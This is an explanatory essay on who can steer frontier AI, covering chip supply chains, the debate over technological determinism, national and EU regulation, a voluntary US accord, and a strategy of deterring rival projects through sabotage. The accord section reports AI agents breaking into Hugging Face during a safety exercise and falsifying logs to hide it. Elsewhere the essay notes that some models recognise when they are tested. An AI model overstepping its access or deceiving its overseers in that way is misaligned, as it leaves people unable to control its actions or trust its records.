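# Can individuals, the United Nations or great powers shape the course of advanced AI?

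## What shaping AI's course means, and who builds AI now

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that learn from data to write, program, analyse and, increasingly, act on their own. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a few companies build nearly all of it. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025.

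People who follow AI disagree about whether anyone can steer its course. Some believe that technology follows its own course and society adapts, a view called technological determinism. Others look to the great powers, the states that can change frontier AI by their own decisions. Today these are mainly the United States and China. Still others hope that the United Nations can steer AI, or that individuals can if they hold the right post at the right moment.

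These claims are hard to judge without first separating the different things "shaping AI" can mean, from delaying one product by six weeks to permanently banning a capability.

### Five things someone could change

The trajectory of AI is the course of its development. At least five parts of it can change separately:

1. Whether anyone builds a given capability at all, for example a system that finds and exploits software flaws with no human help.
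2. When that capability arrives.
3. Who builds it: which company, in which country, under whose laws.
4. What safeguards come with it, such as tests before release or training to refuse dangerous requests.
5. What people use it for. The same skill at finding flaws lets an attacker break in and a defender patch the hole.

An actor may have strong influence over one of these and none over the others. A city council can keep its own police from using face recognition but can't decide whether the technology exists. The UN panel offers some evidence that the last of these can vary on its own. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel attributes the difference to institutions. The comparison is imperfect because the American figure covers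 only young workers, but it suggests that the technology alone doesn't determine its consequences.

### Making a frontier model

Training a frontier model first requires specialised chips, because no others can do enough arithmetic, and very few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them. At each of these steps, the UN panel reports, one supplier holds 80% or more of the world market. (Nvidia's share of installed computing power is lower, at a little over 60%, because Google and Amazon also supply their own chips, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).) A handful of company boards make the decisions about chips, along with the governments that license or refuse exports.

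The chips then go into data centres, where many thousands of them run together. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power, or compute, at the end of 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Google and Meta, which also develop frontier models, mostly own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so when they can start training runs depends partly on their cloud providers and the power companies that supply the data centres.

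Then the developer pretrains the model, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training. The model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Software gives it a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the numbers to make the right token slightly more likely. Leading models process tens of trillions of tokens this way, in runs that can last over 100 days, according to Stanford HAI. The company's leadership chooses the data and the size of the run, and outsiders learn little about either. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers released 80 without their training code.

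A freshly pretrained model continues text, and later training turns it into a useful assistant. The developer supplies examples of good answers, sets problems that a program can check automatically (for example, by testing whether code runs), and rewards the behaviour it wants, including refusals. Choices at this stage have large effects. The UN panel cites research in which later training alone raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and concludes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable".

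The last step is release. A company can keep a model for its own staff, sell access through an interface (an API) while holding on to the weights, or publish the weights so that anyone can copy and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. API access was the most common choice in 2025, used for 45 of those 95 models. Once the weights are published, no one can take them back, and the developer loses almost all ability to stop misuse. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the UN panel points out that the developers define those thresholds themselves, with no outside verification.

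So control over chips and data centres largely determines who can build advanced AI. Whether and when a system is built depends mostly on the training run. Safeguards depend on later training and the terms of release. After release, control over use passes from the company to customers, employers and governments. Governments can intervene earlier, but they are poorly placed to do so because their experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

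### Who builds it

Almost all of this happens in the United States and China. According to the UN panel, in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13.

These numbers are less certain than they look. The compute shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, and describe March 2025, well over a year before the panel published them. They also show only where the machines are, not who owns them or who uses them through the cloud. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Still, a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based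 on customs records, also shows the United States far ahead of China. By that estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The panel's model counts differ from those in the AI Index, the source it cites. In that report, Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Its figures come from a February 2026 snapshot of an Epoch AI database that keeps growing, which may explain the gap. On either count, the United States leads China by about five to three. Epoch AI's curators also use their own judgement to decide which models are "notable", based on things like record performance and heavy citation.

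The five-to-one American lead in compute has not produced a comparable lead in model quality. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of the performance rankings several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 the best American model, from Anthropic, led by 2.7%.

The leading American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Universities working alone produced one in total.

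The five American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts OpenAI at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic at a million or more, and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own many more but spread them over advertising, recommendations and (in Google's case) cloud customers. A rule that bound only these five would therefore leave out a lot of hardware, though a newcomer would need other things too.

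That slack is shrinking, because OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year while the world total has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and keep up that relative pace, their share will double in about two and a half years. The companies also have closer business ties than talk of a race suggests. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

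### How fast capability moves

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that leading systems can finish on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. In METR's data as reproduced by the UN panel, that length doubled every 6.6 months over the longer record and every 4.6 months since October 2024. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months. That is slower than during the surge of 2023.

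Test scores can mislead because a model may have seen the answers during training, and some models can tell when they are being tested. A score of 88% also leaves little room to distinguish a very good system from a better one. The panel itself acknowledges that models are weaker on reliability and long, multi-step projects than their headline results suggest. But scores on different tests have moved in the same direction, and none of the measurements here suggests that progress has stalled.

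AI may also speed up its own development. AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, a figure for which the panel cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Writing code is a long way from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones in turn, but it is one reason some forecasters expect the doubling times to shorten further.

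### Leverage, and when it is meaningful

An actor's leverage is how much its choice changes the outcome, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A president can sign a historic order and have no leverage if the same outcome would have happened anyway.

Suppose the head of a frontier company announces that its new model will come out six months late for the sake of safety. If the rented data centre could not have served the model to customers any sooner, she did not choose the delay, but only presented it as a safety decision.

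Suppose the data centre was ready. We then need to compare her choice with a likely replacement's. If the board would otherwise have hired someone who would have spent one month on extra tests, she accounts for only five of the six months.

Two months into her six-month delay, a rival releases an equally capable model, and from then on the world has the capability whatever she does. Under her replacement, the world would have had it after one month, so her delay has moved the date by one month.

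This can be put in a formula. Let T be her release date, T′ her replacement's and R the rival's, all counted in months from the day the model is ready. The shift in the date on which the world gets the capability is

min(T, R) − min(T′, R)

which here is 2 − 1 = 1. If she also had only an even chance of getting the delay past her board, the expected shift is half a month. With the rival a full year behind, the same announcement would have been worth five months. With the rival ready on day one, it would have been worth nothing. The narrow gap between the best American and Chinese models therefore matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to slow things down alone.

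The formula holds R fixed, but a rival may speed up to exploit the opening or take the chance to slow down too. It also measures only timing, the second of the five parts. If her staff spend the six months finding a cheap way to stop a dangerous kind of misuse, and other companies copy it, the safeguard lasts long after the delay stops mattering.

That affects what should count as meaningful. If METR's doubling time is between four and seven months, six weeks is between a fifth and a third of one doubling, while a ten-year ban would span at least seventeen doublings, so it makes no sense to count both simply as having "shaped AI". A reasonable bar is that a change should affect the whole frontier, not just one company's product, and last at least a year, or roughly two to three doublings. A shorter delay can also count if someone uses the time for something that outlasts it, such as fixing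 software that a new model can break into. The one-year threshold is a judgement call, and someone who expects much faster progress could reasonably set it lower.

Meaningful influence can be good or bad. An official whose decision brings a dangerous capability forward by two years across the whole industry has had a lot of influence.

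## The view that no one can steer what gets built

Technological determinists think that people and governments have almost no influence over what gets built in the long run. If one inventor gives up, another finishes the work, and if one country bans a machine, a rival builds it. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, have given the fullest recent statement of this view for AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

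The argument has four steps:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so discoveries become available in an order that nature sets.
2. Once a discovery is within reach, several people get there at about the same time.
3. Whoever adopts it gains wealth or military force.
4. Those who abstain fall behind, until they either adopt it too or lose out to those who did.

Scholars were arguing about all four long before anyone applied them to AI.

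### The order of discovery

The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote the classic defence of the idea that technologies develop in a fixed order. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he argued that the steam mill came after the hand mill because it was the next stage on a single path, and that no society could reach nuclear power without passing through electricity first.

He offered three pieces of evidence. Different inventors often invent the same thing at the same time. Most advances are small steps, so nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from atoms in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years, which would make little sense if inventions came at random.

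Heilbroner saw two constraints behind this. People can't build what they don't understand or what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder, because that required casting large iron parts accurately. Heilbroner admitted that none of this was proof.

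AI fits the pattern rather well. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that key ideas about training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, he argued, someone will find whatever earlier researchers missed. A breakthrough therefore can't come before the computing power it needs, and is unlikely to come long after.

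In *The Future of Humanity* and other works, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture. As EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it, people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that they don't stop developing science and technology. The conjecture is equally consistent with a capability arriving in 2030 or in 2300, so it doesn't help much in judging whether people can shape the next twenty years. The proviso also leaves open the possibility that people will stop.

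Some technologies depend on others, but these dependencies only partly determine the order in which technologies are invented. If invention B needs A, and D needs C, then the four can be invented in 6 of the 24 conceivable orders. People's priorities help determine which of the 6 happens. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which doesn't require a combustion engine. Engineers could have had it ready before cars spread, but drivers waited decades for it.

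Some people hope to use this slack to bring protective inventions forward, a strategy they call differential technological development. Dafoe takes the idea seriously but doubts that it will often work. Someone has to find two viable paths, when knowing even one viable next step is enough to start a good business. They then have to predict the consequences of each path far enough ahead to choose the better one.

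History also has long gaps in the development and use of technology. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, though Drago thinks handcarts would still have been worth having. He also mentions the geared device that Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century, some 1,500 years later.

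A determinist can answer that the wheel did eventually reach Mexico. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since a believer can explain any gap by saying more time is needed. That objection is fair if the claim sets no time limit. But the claim that invention follows *soon* after its preconditions are in place is testable, and cases like these count against it.

Society also affects which version of a technology wins. Heilbroner noted that French and English inventors both introduced interchangeable parts, but the system took root in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because the electricity industry swayed consumers decades ago. Dafoe suspects that people overstate such stories, and that the winning design often won because it was cheaper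 or better. The two explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards, because the winner gets all the investment and becomes cheaper and better anyway.

### Several inventors at once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at around the same time. They concluded that once its preconditions are in place, an invention is inevitable and doesn't depend on any single inventor. They were more cautious than Heilbroner about prediction, because they thought nobody could know an invention in advance.

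The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his reasons was that researchers often abandon their work when they learn that someone has beaten them, so many near-duplicates never appear in the record. The psychologist Dean Simonton later reanalysed Ogburn and Thomas's list, and the technology writer Kelly (2010) takes Simonton's results to mean that inventors are nearly interchangeable.

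But a list of coincidences, however long, can't tell us how often an invention fails to appear, because nobody can list the inventions that no one made. Suppose the number of people who independently reach a given invention in some period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unconnected events, with an average of *m*. The chance that nobody reaches it is then

P(0) = e^(−m)

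With *m* = 1, the chance that no one makes the invention is 37%, the chance that exactly one person does is also 37%, and the chance that two or more do is 26%. About two in five of the inventions that appear would have more than one inventor, enough to fill a very long list, but more than a third of the possible inventions would not appear in that period at all. The chance of a miss falls below 1% only when *m* exceeds about 4.6.

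Frontier AI is probably closer to that higher figure. Several rich companies in two countries are working on similar methods with similar hardware, so a useful idea that one of them missed is unlikely to stay undiscovered for long. But the companies aren't as independent as the formula assumes. They read the same papers, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and rely on the same few chip suppliers, so a shortage or a rule that stops one could stop several.

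Simultaneous invention doesn't show that an invention's owner was predetermined, even when the invention itself was clearly near. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The world would presumably have had the telephone at about the same time either way. The stakes were higher with the jet engine. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their engines about a month apart in 1937, two years before their countries went to war.

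It also does not determine the date. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022. Barnett and colleagues cite this two-year gap as evidence that invention quickly follows opportunity, and the gap is short compared with that for the Greek astronomical device. But a reasonable bar for meaningful influence on AI is a shift of one year, and the gap is twice that.

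Drago goes further and argues that a handful of decisions brought AI forward by decades. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it could have kept the idea secret. Donors backed OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although, by his account, most people there didn't expect it to succeed. These were real choices, but he doesn't show that they sped AI up by decades. He would need to estimate how long another team would have taken to find and publish something similar, and Dafoe's window suggests that it wouldn't have been very long.

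Simultaneous invention has almost no bearing on safeguards. Two companies can train equally capable models in the same month, and one may then publish the weights while the other sells monitored access.

### When competition forces adoption

Inventing something doesn't oblige anyone to use it, so the argument holds only if people can't decline. Dafoe gave a reason why they can't in *On Technological Determinism* (2015).

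Dafoe was writing against the prevailing opinion in his field. An earlier generation of scholars, including Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, had described technology as a force with a direction of its own. Their critics, known as social constructivists, studied closely how people had designed particular things, such as the bicycle, and found dead ends, rival visions and many human decisions, but no autonomous force. Dafoe noticed that scholars tended to find choice when they studied meetings and workshops, and trends that nobody seemed to have chosen when they studied centuries. He thought the scholars working at the larger scale had seen something real but lacked a mechanism to explain it.

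The mechanism Dafoe calls military–economic adaptationism works by selection. A group can live as it likes, using any technology it chooses, until it needs resources that others also want. If one group then gains an advantage from a new technology, the others come under pressure to copy it, and those that don't may lose wealth or territory to those that do. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Wars can be rare, because leaders see the danger and adjust beforehand.

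Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until, in his telling, the skill was lost. Some historians think Japan kept more of its guns than this account suggests. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to demand trade, showed what his cannon could do and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

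Japan's abstention ended abruptly, but it lasted two centuries, and the reasons it lasted indicate when competition doesn't force states to adopt a technology. Japan was an island and hard to invade, as Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, and a kingdom on the open steppe would have had much less time. The pressure is also weaker where states don't expect to fight. Dafoe believes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though claims about national security still influence governments. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states adopt technology faster when they face more competition from other states, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. If so, the pressure to adopt depends partly on international politics, which can get better or worse.

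Barnett and colleagues add that whether governments can restrict a technology depends on whether it has substitutes. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do much the same job, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. They argue that human cloning is not a counterexample because it would take decades or centuries to give any country an edge and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

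This claim is much narrower than the one about the stream and the valley. Drago complains that anyone can defend it by declaring, after the fact, that whatever people gave up wasn't decisive. But Barnett and colleagues commit themselves in advance on AI by predicting that any nation that refuses it will fall far behind.

Drago's better objection is that people can create substitutes on purpose. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on cost. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while both were uneconomic, and now both can compete. So the lack of a good substitute today may only mean that nobody has yet paid to develop one.

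The same disagreement applies to the Mechanize founders' main prediction, that AI agents will replace workers and not just assist them. They write that a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no one there. Drago expects a large market for AI that keeps people competitive, at least while ordinary workers still have money to spend, and he wants talented engineers to build such AI before that changes. The cleaning example is a good argument that replacement scales better where a machine can do the entire job reliably, but it doesn't show how soon that will be true of most jobs or what rules the machines will work under.

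### What the determinists leave open

Barnett and colleagues concede that, for a transformative technology, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and insist only that humanity can't forgo it altogether. If governments can delay AI and regulate its use, they can affect when it arrives, what safeguards it carries and what people do with it, which is a great deal of what people mean by steering. The concession is also in tension with the essay's earlier statement that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way whatever anyone chooses.

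Their own company depends on dates being open. Mechanize exists to hasten full automation, which its founders think will bring medical cures and great abundance, and the essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply. Drago mocks them for recruiting people to bring about the inevitable. There's nothing inconsistent in wanting a good thing sooner, but it only makes sense if people can change when it comes. (Neither side is disinterested. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company with a rival approach. The Mechanize founders came from Epoch AI, and Fortune reported that critics accused them of betraying the cause of AI safety.)

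Heilbroner was more modest from the start. He recommended a "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, in which machines and society shape each other. He also thought determinism was largely true of one period of history, when markets and science had set technical change free but the institutions that might control it were still rudimentary. People therefore experienced technology as an outside force. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

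In a related objection to the Mechanize essay, Kulveit argues that humanity coordinates badly now, but that its ability to act deliberately on a large scale has been growing and could grow further. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern AI research, similarly told the UN Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature".

He's right, but this doesn't refute Dafoe's argument. The competition that reached Japan in 1853 also consisted entirely of human decisions, but no one in Japan could have stopped it. A race that people created can still trap each person in it. They can get out only if enough competitors change course together, or if one is far enough ahead to slow down safely.

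Another essay in the same dispute, *Human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what curtails human agency. It also criticises a different answer to fatalism, which holds that the outcomes of technology diverge. The essay argues that this answer leans towards the idea that the will of powerful individuals, rather than impersonal forces, decides history.

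### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that anyone can keep advanced AI scarce, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they explicitly reject determinism and expect people and institutions to stay in control. Their examples of "normal" technology include electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually, while people adapted.

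Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work. AI methods can improve every few months, while organisations take years to change. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around electric motors. Adoption is even slower where errors can kill, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

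If this is right, a company does not change medicine or law just by training a much better model. Hospitals, courts, insurers and regulators still have to decide what to do with it, and they will decide differently in different countries. The contrast between the American and Danish employment figures is at least consistent with that.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or restricting open-weight models. They expect such limits to fail eventually, because knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. Until then, the limits concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared for when they fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents no matter who has the models. To stop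 fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely on email filters and similar defences. It is hard to prevent a language model from writing such emails, because out of context a fraudulent message often looks just like an honest one.

Slow adoption is more reassuring about jobs than about misuse. A health service has to change the habits of thousands of people before AI transforms it, but a gang of hackers needs only one model that finds software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. That works if defenders act promptly, but many of them are the large, cautious institutions whose slowness the argument relies on. AI companies can also use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change.

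Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the scope of their claim. In a guide to the essay in September 2025, they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Both groups agreed that strong artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about how soon such systems will come. Someone who expects them within a few years can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electricity and still want to limit who builds such systems.

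## The view that the great powers can

Narayanan and Kapoor expect any attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands to fail eventually. People who believe the great powers can shape AI's course think such an attempt could work for a long time before it fails, because AI companies depend on governments for much of what they need.

A government can withhold things that a frontier developer needs without knowing how to train a model. The developer needs planning permission for its data centres, enough electricity to run them, and chips, which often cross borders under a government licence. It also needs protection, because its most valuable asset, the model weights, could be stolen on a few hard drives, and no private security team can reliably keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

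Some leaders already talk as if they could decide the course of advanced AI. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the midterm elections earlier that month, voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres at home.

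The argument is stronger because American and Chinese institutions produce well over four-fifths of the world's notable models. A company that delays a model on its own gains time only until a rival releases an equally good one. In the earlier example, the head of a company held a model back for six months but delayed the arrival of such a model by only one, because a rival released an equally good model after two months and her likely replacement would have waited one month anyway. If both companies were American, the US government could impose the six-month delay on the rival too, and the delay would last until the best Chinese developer caught up. If China imposed the same rule, few companies would remain outside it.

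But governments need the companies too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against attacks using Chinese models was for American labs "to continue at the frontier" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). A government that believes this has little wish to slow its labs, even though it has the power to. So it is much easier to argue that great powers are able to steer AI than that they will.

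### What a government can do at home

Licensing is the strongest ordinary tool a government has. The government forbids an activity and then permits it case by case, as the United States does with nuclear reactors. An AI licensing office could refuse a training run before it began, so it could affect whether a capability appears at all. It would need a rule for which runs require permission, and lawmakers usually choose a threshold of compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), because a developer can estimate it in advance. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

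Mandatory testing is a milder measure that requires the developer to run certain tests, or let officials run them, before release. The requirement mostly affects safeguards, and it affects timing only if a bad result blocks the release. Officials also need tests that a model can't recognise as tests.

If a developer is liable for the harm its model does, it has a financial reason to take precautions, even ones no regulator has thought of. This works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected bill is at most $5 billion, so it has far too little incentive to be careful.

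Governments are also customers, and they can evidently use their purchasing power to weaken safeguards as well as to strengthen them. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep it out of military work. Anthropic sued.

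Finally, a government can take over a project. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railways in December 1917, and the government ran them until 1920. Courts can block a takeover, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it ruled that President Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills. A government could seize an AI company's data centres and model weights, but the researchers could resign, so the company would probably be harder than a railway to run against the wishes of its staff.

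### The rules now in force

The European Union has the strongest law on frontier models. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document it, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

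For the first year the European Commission couldn't punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can go as far as making the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

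These powers cover what companies sell in Europe, so a company can still train a model in Texas and offer it everywhere else. The Commission is relying on companies' reluctance to lose a large market. That reluctance will probably get them to comply with paperwork and testing requirements, but it might not be enough for a rule that delayed them by a year.

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Much of this regulation concerns speech, and the 2023 measures require output to uphold "core socialist values". They also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, and a dangerous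 capability would first appear in such models. Still, officials could add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge to the existing pre-release checks without building a new system.

The United States hosts the most developers and has the weakest national rules of the three. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

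States have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires a licence. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a large developer can spend on computing. Anthropic, for example, could pay up to $15 billion a year under its deal to rent xAI's data centres.

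Trump has tried to stop states from making such rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had already refused to block those laws when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Congress has not passed a general national law on frontier safety either. In late November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was still urging her colleagues to rein in the labs, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, the American government broadcaster VOA reported. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two narrower bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, but neither had passed by late November, Frudd noted.

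The administration has chosen a voluntary agreement instead. In September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of any kind. The Accord has the right members, since they include all five leading American developers, but it has no legal force.

On 3 December officials and the companies set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee review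 its compliance.

The item on computer systems responds to a real problem. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of these milestones sets a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. In the near term, the Accord is likely to change, at most, how well companies monitor their own systems. Better monitoring would be useful, though some companies might have improved it anyway after a summer of break-ins.

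So different governments hold legal power and physical control. The European Union can recall a model, but few of the companies that make these models are based there. The United States could stop most of the world's frontier training but has instead asked for auditors.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Both governments might behave differently if they came to believe that superintelligence was close and would let its owner dominate the world. Superintelligence here has its older meaning of AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out what the two governments should do in that case. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a data company.

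They first argue that a state that is behind in AI has good reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. If the project succeeds and the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, it may gain weapons that make everyone else's defences useless, and if the rival loses control, the result could be a catastrophe for every country.

It also has the means, because large data centres are fragile and hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation. A state would start by spying on the project and could then sabotage it covertly, for instance through insiders who corrupt a training run. It could next launch open cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, then physically attack the data centres, and eventually threaten other targets.

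They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), and argue that it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. Both sides can go on developing and using AI, but neither can safely make a sudden bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore warn against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which China would notice and could disable.

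To make this more stable, they suggest that states say in advance which projects would provoke them, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. States should also track AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. And each country should strengthen its own economy and chip industry so that it doesn't depend on a rival.

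This approach is attractive mainly because the two governments don't need to trust each other. Neither has to sign anything or give up AI, and each acts only in its own interest.

Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run for superintelligence may look from outside like one for a better office assistant. The decisive advance might even be a new algorithm running in a data centre built years earlier. Spies inside the company could help, but a government would still have to decide that this project, unlike earlier ones, justified risking a war.

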